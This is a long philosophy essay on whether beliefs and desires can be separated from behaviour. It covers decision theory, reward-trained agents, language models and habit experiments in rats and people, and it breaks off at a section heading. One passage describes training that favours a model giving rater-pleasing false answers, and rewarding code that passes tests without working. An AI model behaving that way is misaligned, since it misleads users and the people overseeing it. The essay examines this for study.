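On the first description, Mina thinks there is a one in four chance of a wider road, and that a wider road would be twice as bad as the bypass would be good. On the second, she thinks the chance is one in eight, but that a wider road would be five times as bad as the bypass would be good. The two descriptions differ in both her beliefs and her desires, but by Jeffrey's averaging rule they give the same ranking of every possible piece of news.

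| News | Desirability, first description | Desirability, second description |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass | 1 | 0.8 |
| Bypass or no change | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| No change | 0 | 0 |
| Bypass or wider road | 0 | 0 |
| Any of the three | 0 | 0 |
| No change or wider road | −1 | −1.33 |
| Wider road | −2 | −4 |

The second description comes from the first by these formulas, with a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.25 and d = 1:

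C′(X) = C(X) × (cV(X) + d)

V′(X) = (aV(X) + b) / (cV(X) + d)

Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, sets out a theorem by Ethan Bolker on when the new pair gives the same preferences as the old one. There are three conditions:

- ad − bc > 0. This makes V′ rise whenever V rises, so the order stays the same.
- cV(T) + d = 1, where T is a proposition that is bound to be true. This keeps the credences adding up to 1.
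- cV(X) + d > 0 for every X that isn't impossible. This keeps the credences positive.

Mina's case meets all three. The first quantity is 1, the second is 1 because V(T) is 0, and the third is never lower than 0.5. With these values of a and b, credence times desirability is also the same on both descriptions. For the wider road, 0.25 × (−2) and 0.125 × (−4) are both −0.5.

Bolker's theorem also rules out every pair that doesn't come from these formulas, but only if every proposition can be divided into more specific ones without end. If there are only three cases, other pairs fit too, such as credences of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 with desirabilities of 1, 0 and −1.

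Giving Mina news and watching how she responds doesn't show which description is right. If she learns that the council has dropped the bypass, her credence in a wider road rises to a half on the first description and a third on the second. But on both descriptions she still prefers no change to a wider road, and her ranking of any more specific news about those two outcomes is the same.

### Savage and the worth of an outcome

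Leonard Savage's decision theory, published in 1954, determines beliefs and desires more precisely because it uses more preferences. Savage imagines acts that attach any outcome to any state of the world, including acts that nobody could perform, such as Broome's example of making tomorrow's weather depend on a coin toss. If someone's preferences over all such acts are consistent, only one set of credences fits them, and only the zero and unit of the desirability scale are arbitrary.

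This result assumes that an outcome has the same value whatever the state of the world. Suppose Tom prefers a ticket that pays £10 if it rains tomorrow to one that pays £10 if it doesn't. He may give rain a probability of 0.6 and value £10 at 1 in any weather. Or he may give rain a probability of 0.5 and value £10 at 1.2 if it rains, because he would need a taxi, and at 0.8 if it doesn't. Either way, the first ticket is worth 0.6 to him and the second 0.4. If the value of every other prize varies with the weather by the same factors, both descriptions give every bet on the weather the same value.

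We can do this with any positive factors, as long as we adjust the credences to compensate. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* discusses several kinds of representation, including those with state-dependent worth, and finds that some fit the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent. That seems right about Tom, since he expects rain in only one of the descriptions.

Savage's outcomes are supposed to include everything the person cares about, so a defender could say that £10 on a wet day and £10 on a dry day are different outcomes. But Savage's proof needs constant acts, which lead to the same outcome in every state, so Tom would need an attitude to an act that gives him the outcome "£10 on a wet day" even if the day is dry. Elliott (2021) notes in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation* that constant acts are more plausible if a person cares about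 very little, because the outcomes can then be described coarsely. For Tom, a coarse description would leave out the weather, which caused the problem.

### Interpreting Karl

Some philosophers think these results are about what beliefs and desires are, as well as how we find out about them. Interpretivists hold that having a belief or desire consists in its being part of the best overall interpretation of one's behaviour. In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), Lewis imagined working out the beliefs and desires of a man called Karl from physical facts alone. The interpretation has to make Karl's behaviour sensible given his evidence, and Lewis later argued that many interpretations would do this equally well.

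Elliott illustrates the argument with three possibilities that neither Karl's evidence nor his actions could ever distinguish. For example, they might differ only in the number of planets in a remote galaxy. On one interpretation, Karl has credences of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in the possibilities and assigns them values of 3, 6 and 9. On another, his credences are 0.3, 0.3 and 0, and his values are 7, 7 and 5. On both, his total credence in the three is 0.6 and their average value, weighted by credence, is 7, so he would behave identically. But he considers the third possibility the most likely of the three on the first interpretation and rules it out on the second.

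To solve this, Lewis added a principle of charity, which favours attitudes that would be reasonable for someone who had lived Karl's life. Elliott agrees with Lewis that choices and evidence are not enough, and argues that theorems like Savage's don't show otherwise. These theorems require a complete preference ranking, and to get one from choices we would have to know, for every pair of options, which one Karl would choose if he had only those two. But taking away someone's other options can change what they believe. If a waiter in a steakhouse says that only the fish and the soup are left, a diner may start to have doubts about the kitchen and no longer want the fish.

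If several interpretations are equally good by every standard, interpretivists usually say that there is no fact about which is correct. Philosophers who think that Karl's beliefs and desires are internal states that don't depend on what he does can say that there is a fact about which is correct, but that his behaviour doesn't reveal it.

### Agents that make mistakes

Mina, Tom and Karl are all consistent, whereas real people forget things, plan badly and act on false beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a machine designed to infer what a human wants by watching her. They model the human as a reward function and a planner. The reward function, R, specifies how much she values each action in each situation. The planner, p, which includes her biases and errors, turns those values into behaviour.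 Her policy, π, specifies the action she actually takes in each situation. A planner and a reward function fit her if p(R) = π.

With a strange enough planner, any reward function fits any policy. Suppose Dan plays chess every evening and usually loses. We would say that he wants to win and isn't very good, but other pairs predict exactly the same moves:

- He doesn't want anything, and his planner produces these moves regardless.
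- He wants to make precisely the moves he makes, and plans perfectly.
- He wants to avoid precisely those moves, and always does what he least wants to do.
- He wants to lose, but his planner treats a wish to lose as an ordinary mediocre player's treats a wish to win.

When several hypotheses fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates a planner and a reward function. This measure doesn't favour the sensible description of Dan. A program that generates any fitting pair can use it to calculate his policy, and a few more lines can turn that policy into any of the first three pairs in the list. So those three are always about as simple as the simplest pair that fits. The fourth is about as simple as the sensible pair, because it only reverses both parts of that pair.

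They argue that the sensible pair is more complex than the first three because it has to specify Dan's biases in detail. In one experiment they mention, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planning would have to explain why. This part of the argument is informal, and they present its conclusion as a conjecture. The results about simplicity also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible pair has the shortest program.

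Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that nobody can infer goals from behaviour without "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People often agree about each other's goals, so they must share some of these assumptions. For example, if Dan groans when he is checkmated, his opponent may take the groan as a sign that he wanted to win. The groan is itself behaviour, so this interpretation already assumes something about how Dan's wants affect the noises he makes.

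### What later work has added

Later researchers have mostly worked out how much an observer can infer under particular assumptions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys two fields, one in economics and one in machine learning, that infer preferences from sequences of choices. Both assume that people maximise expected reward, and economists often also treat a person's rate of discounting the future as known. Even under these assumptions, several reward functions can fit the same behaviour. The inferred preferences can still be useful, and in one application to 110 million Google Maps trips they improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. The engineers did not need to know whether a driver avoids a hill because she dislikes hills or because she thinks the hill will slow her down.

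Other assumptions about planning make the inference harder. Someone might prefer £50 today to £60 next week, but £60 in 53 weeks to £50 in 52. Standard models, in which a reward loses the same proportion of its value with each week of delay, don't allow this pair of preferences. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that when people discount future rewards in other ways, their behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough about the reward function to identify the best policy.

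In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how much an AI system's behaviour tells us about its beliefs if we already know what it is trying to achieve. In their example, a medical system has learned that one treatment works for 40 per cent of patients and another for 60 per cent. Doctors want to use the system for patients whose blood pressure is controlled by a second drug. Two models of the disease match everything the system has seen and done. The treatments would work for 20 and 80 per cent of the new patients under one model, and for 80 and 40 per cent under the other. An observer can't tell which model the system uses, so they can't predict which treatment it will choose.

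Observing the system in more environments narrows the range of possible models. But Bellot and colleagues prove that some of its beliefs can't be determined this way, even if we know its desires. One example is whether the system believes its own decisions are fair, when fairness is defined by comparing how each person fares with how they would have fared in another group. Bellot and colleagues also show that if the system pursues a goal of its own, and we know nothing about how that goal relates to the one we can measure, we can't use its behaviour to predict anything about what it will prefer in a new environment.

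### Ways to narrow the choice

One remedy within Jeffrey's theory is a wider range of desirabilities. With V(T) at 0, Bolker's third condition becomes cV(X) + 1 > 0. Mina's desirabilities run from −2 to 1, so c can be between −1 and 0.5. If they ran from −100 to 100, c would have to be between −0.01 and 0.01, and her credence in the bypass could differ between descriptions by only about 1 per cent of its value. If they had no upper or lower limit, c would have to be 0 and her credences would be fixed.

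Broome points out that nothing could be best or worst for a person with preferences like that, but that this isn't sufficient, and he says it isn't clear what else is needed. Anyone who defends Lewis's desire-as-belief equation also can't use this remedy, because the equation needs V to have upper and lower limits.

*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, an online discussion of Savage and Jeffrey, mentions another remedy, which is to add judgements about which of two things is more probable. This works well for Mina. On the first description, she thinks no change and a wider road are equally likely, and on the second, she thinks no change is twice as likely. If she says they are equally likely, c has to be 0. But her answer counts as evidence only if we assume she is sincerely reporting a belief, which is the kind of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann say we need.

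*The Representation of Beliefs and Desires Within Decision Theory* (Bradley 1997) extends Jeffrey's theory to conditionals. Mina would rank sentences such as "if the council gets a grant, it will build the bypass", as well as "the council builds the bypass", by how much she would like them to be true. Bradley proves that if these preferences are rational, they determine her credences uniquely, and her desirabilities uniquely apart from the choice of scale. The proof requires the probability of a conditional to equal the corresponding conditional probability. Lewis's 1976 result rules this out for conditionals with a fixed content, so Bradley lets their content vary with the context. An experimenter would also have to find choices that reveal Mina's attitudes to conditionals, most of which she cannot make true.

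We could also look for evidence inside the agent. If Mina's brain stored how likely the wider road was separately from how bad it would be, measuring each might show which description was right.

### Why this is not evidence for besires

Even if no choice can show how much of Mina's attitude is belief and how much is desire, it doesn't follow that she has only one state. A surveyor who knows only that a rectangular field has an area of 12 hectares can't work out its length and width, but length and width are still different quantities. Similarly, each description of Mina includes a credence function and a separate desirability function. If she had the credences in the first description but hated the idea of a bypass, she would rank the news differently.

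The argument would also prove too much, because the same problem affects beliefs about the weather and about what is in the refrigerator, which even besire theorists think are ordinary beliefs.

An interpretivist could offer a better version of the argument. They might say that the only real state is Mina's whole preference ranking, and that her beliefs and desires are two parts of a convenient way to describe it. Belief and desire would then have a common basis. But a moral besire would have to be a particular judgement, such as "I ought to help her", while Mina's ranking covers everything she has an attitude to, and nothing in it distinguishes her moral judgements from her other attitudes.

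We also could not detect a besire by finding that a desire is as strong as a belief. Hájek and Pettit point out that Lewis's equation, which sets the two strengths equal, can hold for one pair of probability and utility functions that represents a person and fail for another pair that represents her equally well. They compare the equation to the claim that water freezes at 0 degrees, whose truth depends on the temperature scale.

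The fact that we can't work out someone's beliefs and desires from their choices alone isn't evidence against besires either. Someone who knows only that Nora has stopped visiting her father can't tell whether she has lost the desire to go or no longer believes that she should.

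## Belief-like and desire-like states in systems trained by reward

An engineer can find out what a simple learning program has stored by opening a file and reading the numbers, whereas an observer of Mina would have to work backwards from her choices. In one common kind of program, experience corrects a number when it is wrong, as it should correct a belief, and the same number determines what the program does next, as a desire would.

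### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. A robot that carries lunches from a hospital kitchen to a ward could be trained this way. The robot's state is its situation at a given moment, such as being in the lobby with a lunch on board. Its actions are the moves it can make in that state, such as taking the lift or the ramp. After each action it receives a number called a reward. The engineers might set the reward at 10 for delivering a lunch and −1 for any other move, because moves take time. The robot's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. The purpose of training is to find a policy that brings the robot as much reward as possible in the long run.

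Taking the lift earns −1 straight away, even if it is the best route to the ward. To allow for rewards that come later, many systems store value estimates, which are predictions of the future reward that follows from a state or an action. In Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, the system stores an estimate for every action in every state, and after each step it revises the estimate for the action it has just taken:

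Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The symbols mean the following:

- s is the state the robot was in, a is what it did there, r is the reward it received and s′ is the state it reached.
- max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate for any action available in the new state.
- γ is the discount factor. If it is 0.9, reward that comes one step later counts for nine tenths as much.
- α is the learning rate. If it is 0.5, the estimate moves halfway towards the new figure.

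The part in square brackets is the prediction error, the gap between what the robot predicted and what it now has reason to predict.

Suppose the robot's estimates in the lobby are 4 for the lift and 4.5 for the ramp. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally it tries another at random, and this time it takes the lift. It receives −1 and comes out on the first floor, where its estimates are 8 for turning left and 5 for turning right. The new figure for the lift is −1 + 0.9 × 8, or 6.2. The prediction error is 6.2 − 4, or 2.2, and the estimate rises by half of that, to 5.1. The next time it is in the lobby, the robot will normally take the lift.

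### One number with two jobs

The estimate for the lift is a good candidate for a besire. It has a belief's direction of fit, because it has to change if the lift yields more or less reward than predicted. If the first-floor estimates stayed the same, further trips would move it from 5.1 to 5.65 and then 5.93, closer each time to 6.2. But the estimate also moves the robot, since correcting it was enough to change the robot's route without anyone giving the robot a new goal. Like the judgement about the drowning child, the estimate has two contents. It represents how much reward will follow if the robot takes the lift and then keeps choosing the actions with the highest estimates, and it directs the robot to take the lift.

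*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) counts a state as a belief if it represents how things are, and as a desire if it represents a goal or ranks several possible goals. These definitions allow one number to count as both.

Lewis's proof doesn't rule this out either. The proof is about a desire whose strength equals the credence that something would be good. A value estimate is an expected amount, so it has the same form as Broome's expected goodness, which is consistent with decision theory.

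However, a desire is supposed to persist when its owner sees that it is unsatisfied. If the ward closes and the robot's trips bring no reward, its estimate for the lift falls. The estimate resembles a desire for a means, such as a man's wish to take an umbrella, which fades when the forecast changes. But the man also wants to stay dry, and that desire doesn't depend on the forecast. The robot's table of estimates contains nothing comparable, because the engineers set the reward of 10 for a delivered lunch in the training program, and the robot need not store it.

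### Where the desire might be

A Humean can describe the robot without mentioning besires. On this reading, the estimate of 5.1 is only a belief about future reward, and the desire lies in the rule that picks the highest estimate.

One way to test this is to reverse the rule so that the robot picks the lowest number. Its predictions stay the same, but it now takes the route it predicts to be worst. This suggests that the number is a belief and the motivation comes from elsewhere. But a similar argument would show that the number isn't a belief. Engineers often switch off learning before they put a system into use, and after that no error can correct the number. Its belief-like and desire-like roles both depend on the rest of the system, and the same is presumably true of any state in a human brain.

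A better test changes only the estimates in the table. If we add 3 to each, the lift has 8.1 and the ramp 7.5. Every prediction is now too high by 3, but the robot still prefers the lift by the same margin and makes the same choices until further learning brings the numbers down. So the belief-like part of the state can change while the desire-like part stays the same. However, as long as the rule stays the same, this robot's preference for the lift can't change unless at least one prediction does.

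Other systems show that each job can exist without the other. In an actor–critic system, the critic predicts reward and the actor picks the actions. The critic's predictions help to train the actor but don't pick actions, and engineers can delete the critic after training. Its estimates are the same sort of number as the lunch robot's and are corrected by error in the same way, but it would be odd to call them desires.

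These cases favour the deflationary reading, but it doesn't easily explain what the robot desires. The rule "pick the highest number" doesn't mention lunches, and it would work just as well in a robot that had learned to hide them. This robot delivers lunches because of the reward the engineers chose. Timothy Schroeder's theory of desire might help. On this theory, roughly, to want something is for one's mind to treat it as a reward, in a sense that involves its effect on learning. The robot's desire would then lie in the way deliveries drive its learning, and the value estimates would be beliefs about how to get them. But the robot would lose that desire when the engineers switched off learning, even though it went on delivering lunches as before.

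The value estimate is a besire in Edwards's loose sense because the same state both predicts and motivates. It is not a besire in the strict sense, because the prediction can change while the motivation stays the same.

### Three ways to build the robot

To compare the robot with other designs, suppose that each trip involves a single choice between the lift and the ramp. The lift gets a hot lunch to the ward nine times out of ten and otherwise breaks down, so no lunch arrives. The ramp always works, but it is slow, so the lunch arrives cold. The reward is 10 for a hot lunch, 4 for a cold one and 0 for none.

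A planner stores a world model, which predicts the results of each action, and a separate reward function, which assigns each result a value. It chooses by multiplying the probability of each result by its value. The lift scores 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the ramp scores 4, so the planner takes the lift. If an engineer lowers the lift's chance of working to 0.3, the lift scores 3 and the planner switches to the ramp, though the value of hot lunches is still 10. She could instead make it switch by setting the value of cold lunches to 10, leaving its model of the building unchanged. According to the Humean theory, the thirsty man at the refrigerator likewise has a belief and a desire that can change separately.

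A robot that stores only value estimates has 9 for the lift and 4 for the ramp. The 9 could come from a 0.9 chance of a reward of 10 or from a certain reward of 9, but the robot doesn't store the probability and the reward separately. An observer who knew only Mina's choices faced a similar problem, although Mina might still have had two separate quantities to find.

A system with only a policy stores the probability of taking each action, without any predictions or values. In the lobby, it might store 0.95 for the lift and 0.05 for the ramp. Training raises the probability of actions that led to high reward. The 0.95 isn't a prediction, so it can't be inaccurate the way a value estimate can. At most, someone who knew how the robot was trained could infer from it that taking the lift usually leads to high reward.

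| Design | What it stores about the lift | What an engineer can change separately |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | A 0.9 chance of a hot lunch, and 10 for a hot lunch | The chance or the worth |
| Value estimates only | 9 | Only the combined figure |
| Policy only | A 0.95 probability of taking it | Only the tendency |

Separability is therefore built into the planner. Older approaches to AI often built it in too. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (2025) describes a scheme for programs that keep beliefs, desires and intentions as distinct items. For example, the belief that the store is open can set off a process that affects the desire to buy groceries. Such a process can create, modify or suppress a state, but the belief and the desire remain separate entries.

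In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) describe a newer kind of system, the language agent, which is a large language model connected to files that record its observations, plans and goals in ordinary English. In a simulated town called Smallville, one agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited the other residents and asked them what activities they would like. An experimenter could delete the sentence about the party and leave the agent's memories of its neighbours intact. This would separate the agent's recorded goals from its recorded memories, but it wouldn't remove the tendencies that the language model acquired in training.

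Even in a planner, the desire-like part may also be belief-like. Many planners have to learn what is rewarding, so they store a reward model that predicts the reward each result will bring. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes a design in which the reward function is in the outside world, the agent's desires attach to items in its world model, and a further process keeps adjusting the desires to match the reward. If the desire for hot lunches is stronger than the reward warrants, the process weakens it, much as experience lowers a value estimate that is too high. So the engineer can separate the agent's beliefs about the building from the value it places on a lunch, but that value is still both corrected for error and used to choose actions.

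Anyone can see what a small table stores separately. Most modern systems instead use neural networks, which turn an input into an output through many intermediate steps, using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A network trained to output only action probabilities might still develop internal activity that tracks whether the lift is working, because this would help it choose actions. If so, it would contain something more belief-like than its outputs suggest. Nobody designs or labels such activity, so researchers have to find out whether it exists and whether it can change without changing what the network pursues.

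### How language models are trained

A large language model is a neural network that produces text. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* divides the training of systems such as ChatGPT into two main phases. In the first, the model receives the beginning of an existing text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or part of a word. For example, if the text is *Anna Karenina* up to "every unhappy family is unhappy in its own", training adjusts the weights to make "way" more probable. This process repeats over a vast quantity of text.

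In the second phase, people or other AI systems rate the model's responses, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. Developers often train a second network to predict the ratings and use its predictions as the reward. They also use tasks that a program can score, such as solving mathematical problems with known answers or writing software that has to pass tests.

Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that the first phase of training rewards plausible continuations and doesn't directly reward a model for representing the world or the truth. But some representation of physics helps a model predict the next word of a physics textbook. *Can AI systems have free will?* likewise suggests that training that isn't aimed at belief or truth could, as a by-product, produce some internal states that play the role of beliefs. Models trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello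 provide some evidence for this, since researchers could work out the position on the board from the models' internal activity.

The second phase then adjusts the same weights according to what earns a high rating. Suppose that it includes 100 factual questions. On 90 of them the raters prefer the true answer, and on the other 10 they share a popular misconception and prefer a false one. A model that always gave the answer it represented as true would please the raters 90 times. A model that gave whatever answer the raters would like would please them 100 times, so training favours the second kind of behaviour. There are at least two ways the weights could produce it:

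- The model still represents which answers are true, and has also learned when to give a different one.
- The model no longer represents the truth on the 10 disputed questions, and has a single state that tracks what raters approve of.

The two models would give the same answers to all 100 questions. In the first, what is true and what is rewarded are separable, at least in principle. In the second, they have merged, but the merged state need not be a besire. Like the value estimate, it could be a belief about what earns approval, combined with a tendency to say whatever earns it. Automatic scoring can have a similar effect. If software tests check only some of the cases a program has to handle, a program that passes them will usually work, but training rewards passing the tests whether or not the program works.

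A real model may keep belief-like and desire-like states apart on some topics and merge them on others. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) proposes a general way to tell the two apart when a model represents the people whose writing it has learned from. A belief is a component of the model's internal state that carries a lot of information about what such a person has observed. A desire is a component that is independent of those observations but carries a lot of information about what the person does. The paper adds that the two may be hard to separate in an undivided network.

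By this criterion, the lunch robot's estimate for the lift isn't a desire, because it depends on what happened on earlier trips. The estimate carries information about both experience and action, as we would expect of a besire, but so do ordinary beliefs. Someone's belief that it is raining depends on what she saw and helps to predict whether she will take an umbrella. Many desires also depend on observation, such as the wish to see a film after watching the trailer. The criterion could help researchers find candidates for beliefs and desires, but it wouldn't identify besires.

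### Who says that AI systems have beliefs and desires

Philosophers have written a good deal about whether AI systems have beliefs and desires, but hardly anything about whether they have besires. Work that draws on Millikan has mostly been about other questions. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), for example, applies her theory of language to whether a model's words mean anything, and is not about pushmi-pullyu representations.

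Whether the lunch robot has beliefs and desires depends on the theory. Robert Stalnaker defined each in terms of the other. On his account, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's others were true. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, a simple reinforcement learning agent could have beliefs on this sort of theory if it responded to changes in its surroundings in ways that promoted its goals. Interpretivists, who look for the best overall explanation of behaviour, can also attribute beliefs to such an agent.

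Patrick Butlin pays more attention to how the system works. He argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency, and that those that use a model of their environment to search ahead can act for reasons. If he is right, the planner has a form of agency that the other two robots lack.

Some theories of belief and desire require more. Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor hold that beliefs and desires are internal states that have content, cause behaviour and mostly follow the patterns of everyday psychology. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that language agents easily meet this standard, because their stored sentences have meanings and affect what they do. On Eric Schwitzgebel's theory, believing something partly consists in being disposed to have certain conscious experiences, so a machine without experiences could be at most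 a borderline case of belief.

Language models without such files are harder to classify. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that the models represent the world, but find the evidence inconclusive on whether they have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. AI agents that write software can break a task into parts, run tests and revise a plan that fails, so it is natural to say that they have beliefs about the code and want to meet the user's specification. But the user supplies the goal, many agents begin each session with no memory of the last, and their behaviour reflects a mixture of influences from training and instructions that may not form a coherent set of desires.

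Murray Shanahan and others point out that a small change in the wording of a prompt can produce very different behaviour, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this potentially the most serious objection and suggest two possible replies. Each conversation might create a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Or the model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and its answers might vary because it doesn't always say what it believes.

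The second reply assumes that what is true and what is rewarded can be separated inside the model. If the model has merged the two on some topic, it has no belief on that topic to hide, and its changing answers aren't lies. Whether the reply works therefore depends on how the model represents the topic internally, and talking to the model doesn't establish that.

Shanahan and his co-authors recommend treating a model's conversation as role play. We can then use words such as "wants" and "thinks" to predict what it will say, as we do with a character in a play, without taking them literally. In *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026), Henry Shevlin objects to a stronger version of this view, that models have no mental states at all. He argues that we can predict what an improvised character will do because the actor has real intentions, so if there is no actor behind a model's characters,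 it is unclear why the predictions succeed. A sceptic can answer that the model has learned patterns from a lot of human writing. Shevlin thinks this answer fits early models, whose personalities shifted constantly, better than recent assistants that keep a consistent character, take in new information and cooperate with other agents.

Unreliable behaviour is also weaker evidence against a system having beliefs than it first appears. Language models became known for miscounting the letter r in "strawberry". Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues explain in *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) that a model may receive the word in chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters. They compare the mistake to one caused by a limit of perception. They defend the modest view that we may attribute beliefs and desires to language models unless we find good reason not to, but should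 be much more cautious about attributing consciousness.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers avoids part of the dispute by describing the models as having quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something with the belief, whether or not it really has that belief. These terms are useful for discussing whether a model "thinks" it is writing code for Windows or for Linux, but less useful for finding besires. The value-only robot and the planner can behave identically for months, and they would then have the same quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires.

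Shevlin distinguishes between shallow and deep mental concepts. A concept is shallow if it applies mainly on the basis of behaviour and general function, and deep if it also requires a particular kind of internal process. He thinks nausea is deep but belief and desire are fairly shallow, which is why they might apply to language models. He also suggests that belief may be a matter of degree along several dimensions, such as responsiveness to evidence and usefulness in reasoning, and cites Andy Egan's proposal that some delusions are halfway between belief and imagination. A state might similarly be halfway between belief and desire.

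But even if belief and desire are shallow concepts, besire is a deep one. Whether a system has a besire depends on its internal workings as well as its behavior, because a single state must function as both belief and desire. A state that scored moderately well on every dimension of belief and of desire could still have two parts, one of which could change without the other.

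## Revaluation tests in animals, people and learning agents

The lunch robot that stores only value estimates and the robot that plans can both take the lift for months. An engineer who can't read their files could still tell them apart by changing the value of a hot lunch. Suppose the patients go off hot food, and the reward for a hot lunch drops from 10 to 0. The engineer carries both robots to the ward door, where they receive the new reward without having taken the lift. Back in the lobby, the planner multiplies 0.9 by 0 and takes the ramp, which still scores 4. The other robot takes the lift, because its stored value for the lift is still 9 and nothing connects that number with hot lunches. It switches to the ramp only after two unrewarded trips, which lower the stored value to 4.5 and then 2.25 at a learning rate of 0.5.

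The engineer has run a revaluation test, which changes either an outcome's value or what leads to it, then checks whether behaviour changes without new practice. If an agent stores what an act leads to separately from the outcome's value, its behaviour should change at once. If a single number combines the two, its behaviour should lag until it has practised the act again. Psychologists were running such tests on rats eight years before Watkins introduced Q-learning.

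### Rats and spoiled food

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind regardless of whether they pressed. They then conditioned an aversion to the earned food in the experimental group and to the free food in the control group. When the rats went back to the lever, the experimental group pressed less than the control group.

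The rats received no food during this test (psychologists call this extinction), so they couldn't learn by pressing that the lever now produced something unpleasant. The control group had also acquired an aversion, so a general loss of appetite or a bad memory of the laboratory wouldn't explain the difference. A later test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. Adams and Dickinson got the same result in two versions of the experiment, one with the two foods on separate days and one alternating them within each session.

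Researchers usually create the aversion with lithium chloride, which makes rats feel sick. In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, rats had food pellets on one day and sugar solution on another. The researchers injected them with lithium chloride after one and salt water after the other, and repeated this two-day cycle five times. This gave each rat an aversion to one outcome but not the other, so the researchers could compare its responses to the two.

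Nobody had changed what the lever did, but the rats in the experimental group pressed it less. The simplest explanation is that each rat had separately stored that pressing produces this food and how good the food is, and that only the second had changed. This fits the Humean view that beliefs and desires are separate states, and it counts against treating the rat's motivation to press as part of a besire about the lever.

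The result depends on how long the rats have practised. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports that Dickinson, Adams and others found that rats press less for a spoiled food after moderate training, but keep pressing for it after extensive training. Psychologists call the flexible behaviour goal-directed action and the inflexible behaviour habit.

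A habitual rat still knows that the food has gone bad. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1* describes rats that had received amphetamine, which speeds up habit formation. After the researchers spoiled the food, these rats pressed the lever as often as rats with no aversion, but went to the food tray less. The food's new value therefore affected their visits to the tray but not their lever pressing. If the rat has a fused state, that state is about pressing the lever, and the rat's other behaviour towards the food can still depend on separate states.

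Rats in *Stimulus control of habits* also showed the lag. Those with an aversion to sugar pellets pressed as much as the others while no pellets arrived, but pressed less once pressing produced pellets again. The value-only robot behaves the same way with the lift.

### The overtraining effect in people

Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that practice has the same effect on people. They trained 16 people for one day and 15 for three days to press keys for two snacks. Each person then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it, which removes a desire much as drinking water does in Park's thirst case. Those trained for three days kept pressing for that snack more than those trained for one day.

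De Wit and colleagues tried to produce the effect in five experiments and failed each time. The table gives a Bayes factor for each experiment, which is how many times more probable the results are if extra training makes no difference to flexibility than if it does. A figure below 1 therefore favours an effect.

| Task | People | Shorter training | Longer training | Bayes factor against an effect |
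|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedals to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal | 1.77 |
| Pedals to avoid a noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal | 0.71 |
| Keys to win coins | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal | 4.04 |
| Keys to win snacks, New York | 64 | 1,897 presses on average | 8,642 presses on average | 3.96 |
| Keys to win snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | 2,105 presses on average | 11,407 presses on average | 3.71 |

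In the shock experiment, each pedal prevented a shock to one wrist. The experimenters then disconnected the wires on one side and told the participant that no more shocks would come from there. Use of the pedal for that side fell by 74 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for the other side, and the longer training didn't significantly change this. In the coin experiment, a fictional stock market crash meant that some coins now subtracted points. The two snack experiments copied Tricomi's procedure closely.

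The noise experiment came closest to showing an effect. People given 48 trials per signal seemed less flexible than those given 4, but, oddly, people given 96 did not.

People may still have habits despite these failures. In every experiment people sometimes responded for outcomes they no longer had any use for, especially in the snack experiments, but longer training didn't make them do so more often. De Wit and colleagues suggest that three days may be too short to form a habit, since a diary study found that new habits took 66 days on average to form, and sometimes up to 254. They also note that Tricomi's participants were lying in a noisy brain scanner, which may have made it harder to act on their goals.

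A later study, *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, lists two more teams that couldn't reproduce Tricomi's result, but reports a success of its own. Participants used a game-like phone app in their daily lives, and those who trained for longer were less sensitive to the loss of a reward's value. But the people who engaged most with the app, and therefore practiced most, were more likely to stay flexible, so repetition alone doesn't predict who will form a habit.

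Experimenters can also leave the reward's value alone and change what the response does, for example so that pressing now prevents the reward. This tests the belief about what the response does, whereas devaluation tests the desire for the reward. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) found that this test, like devaluation, didn't detect the effect of long training in people.

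### A task with six states

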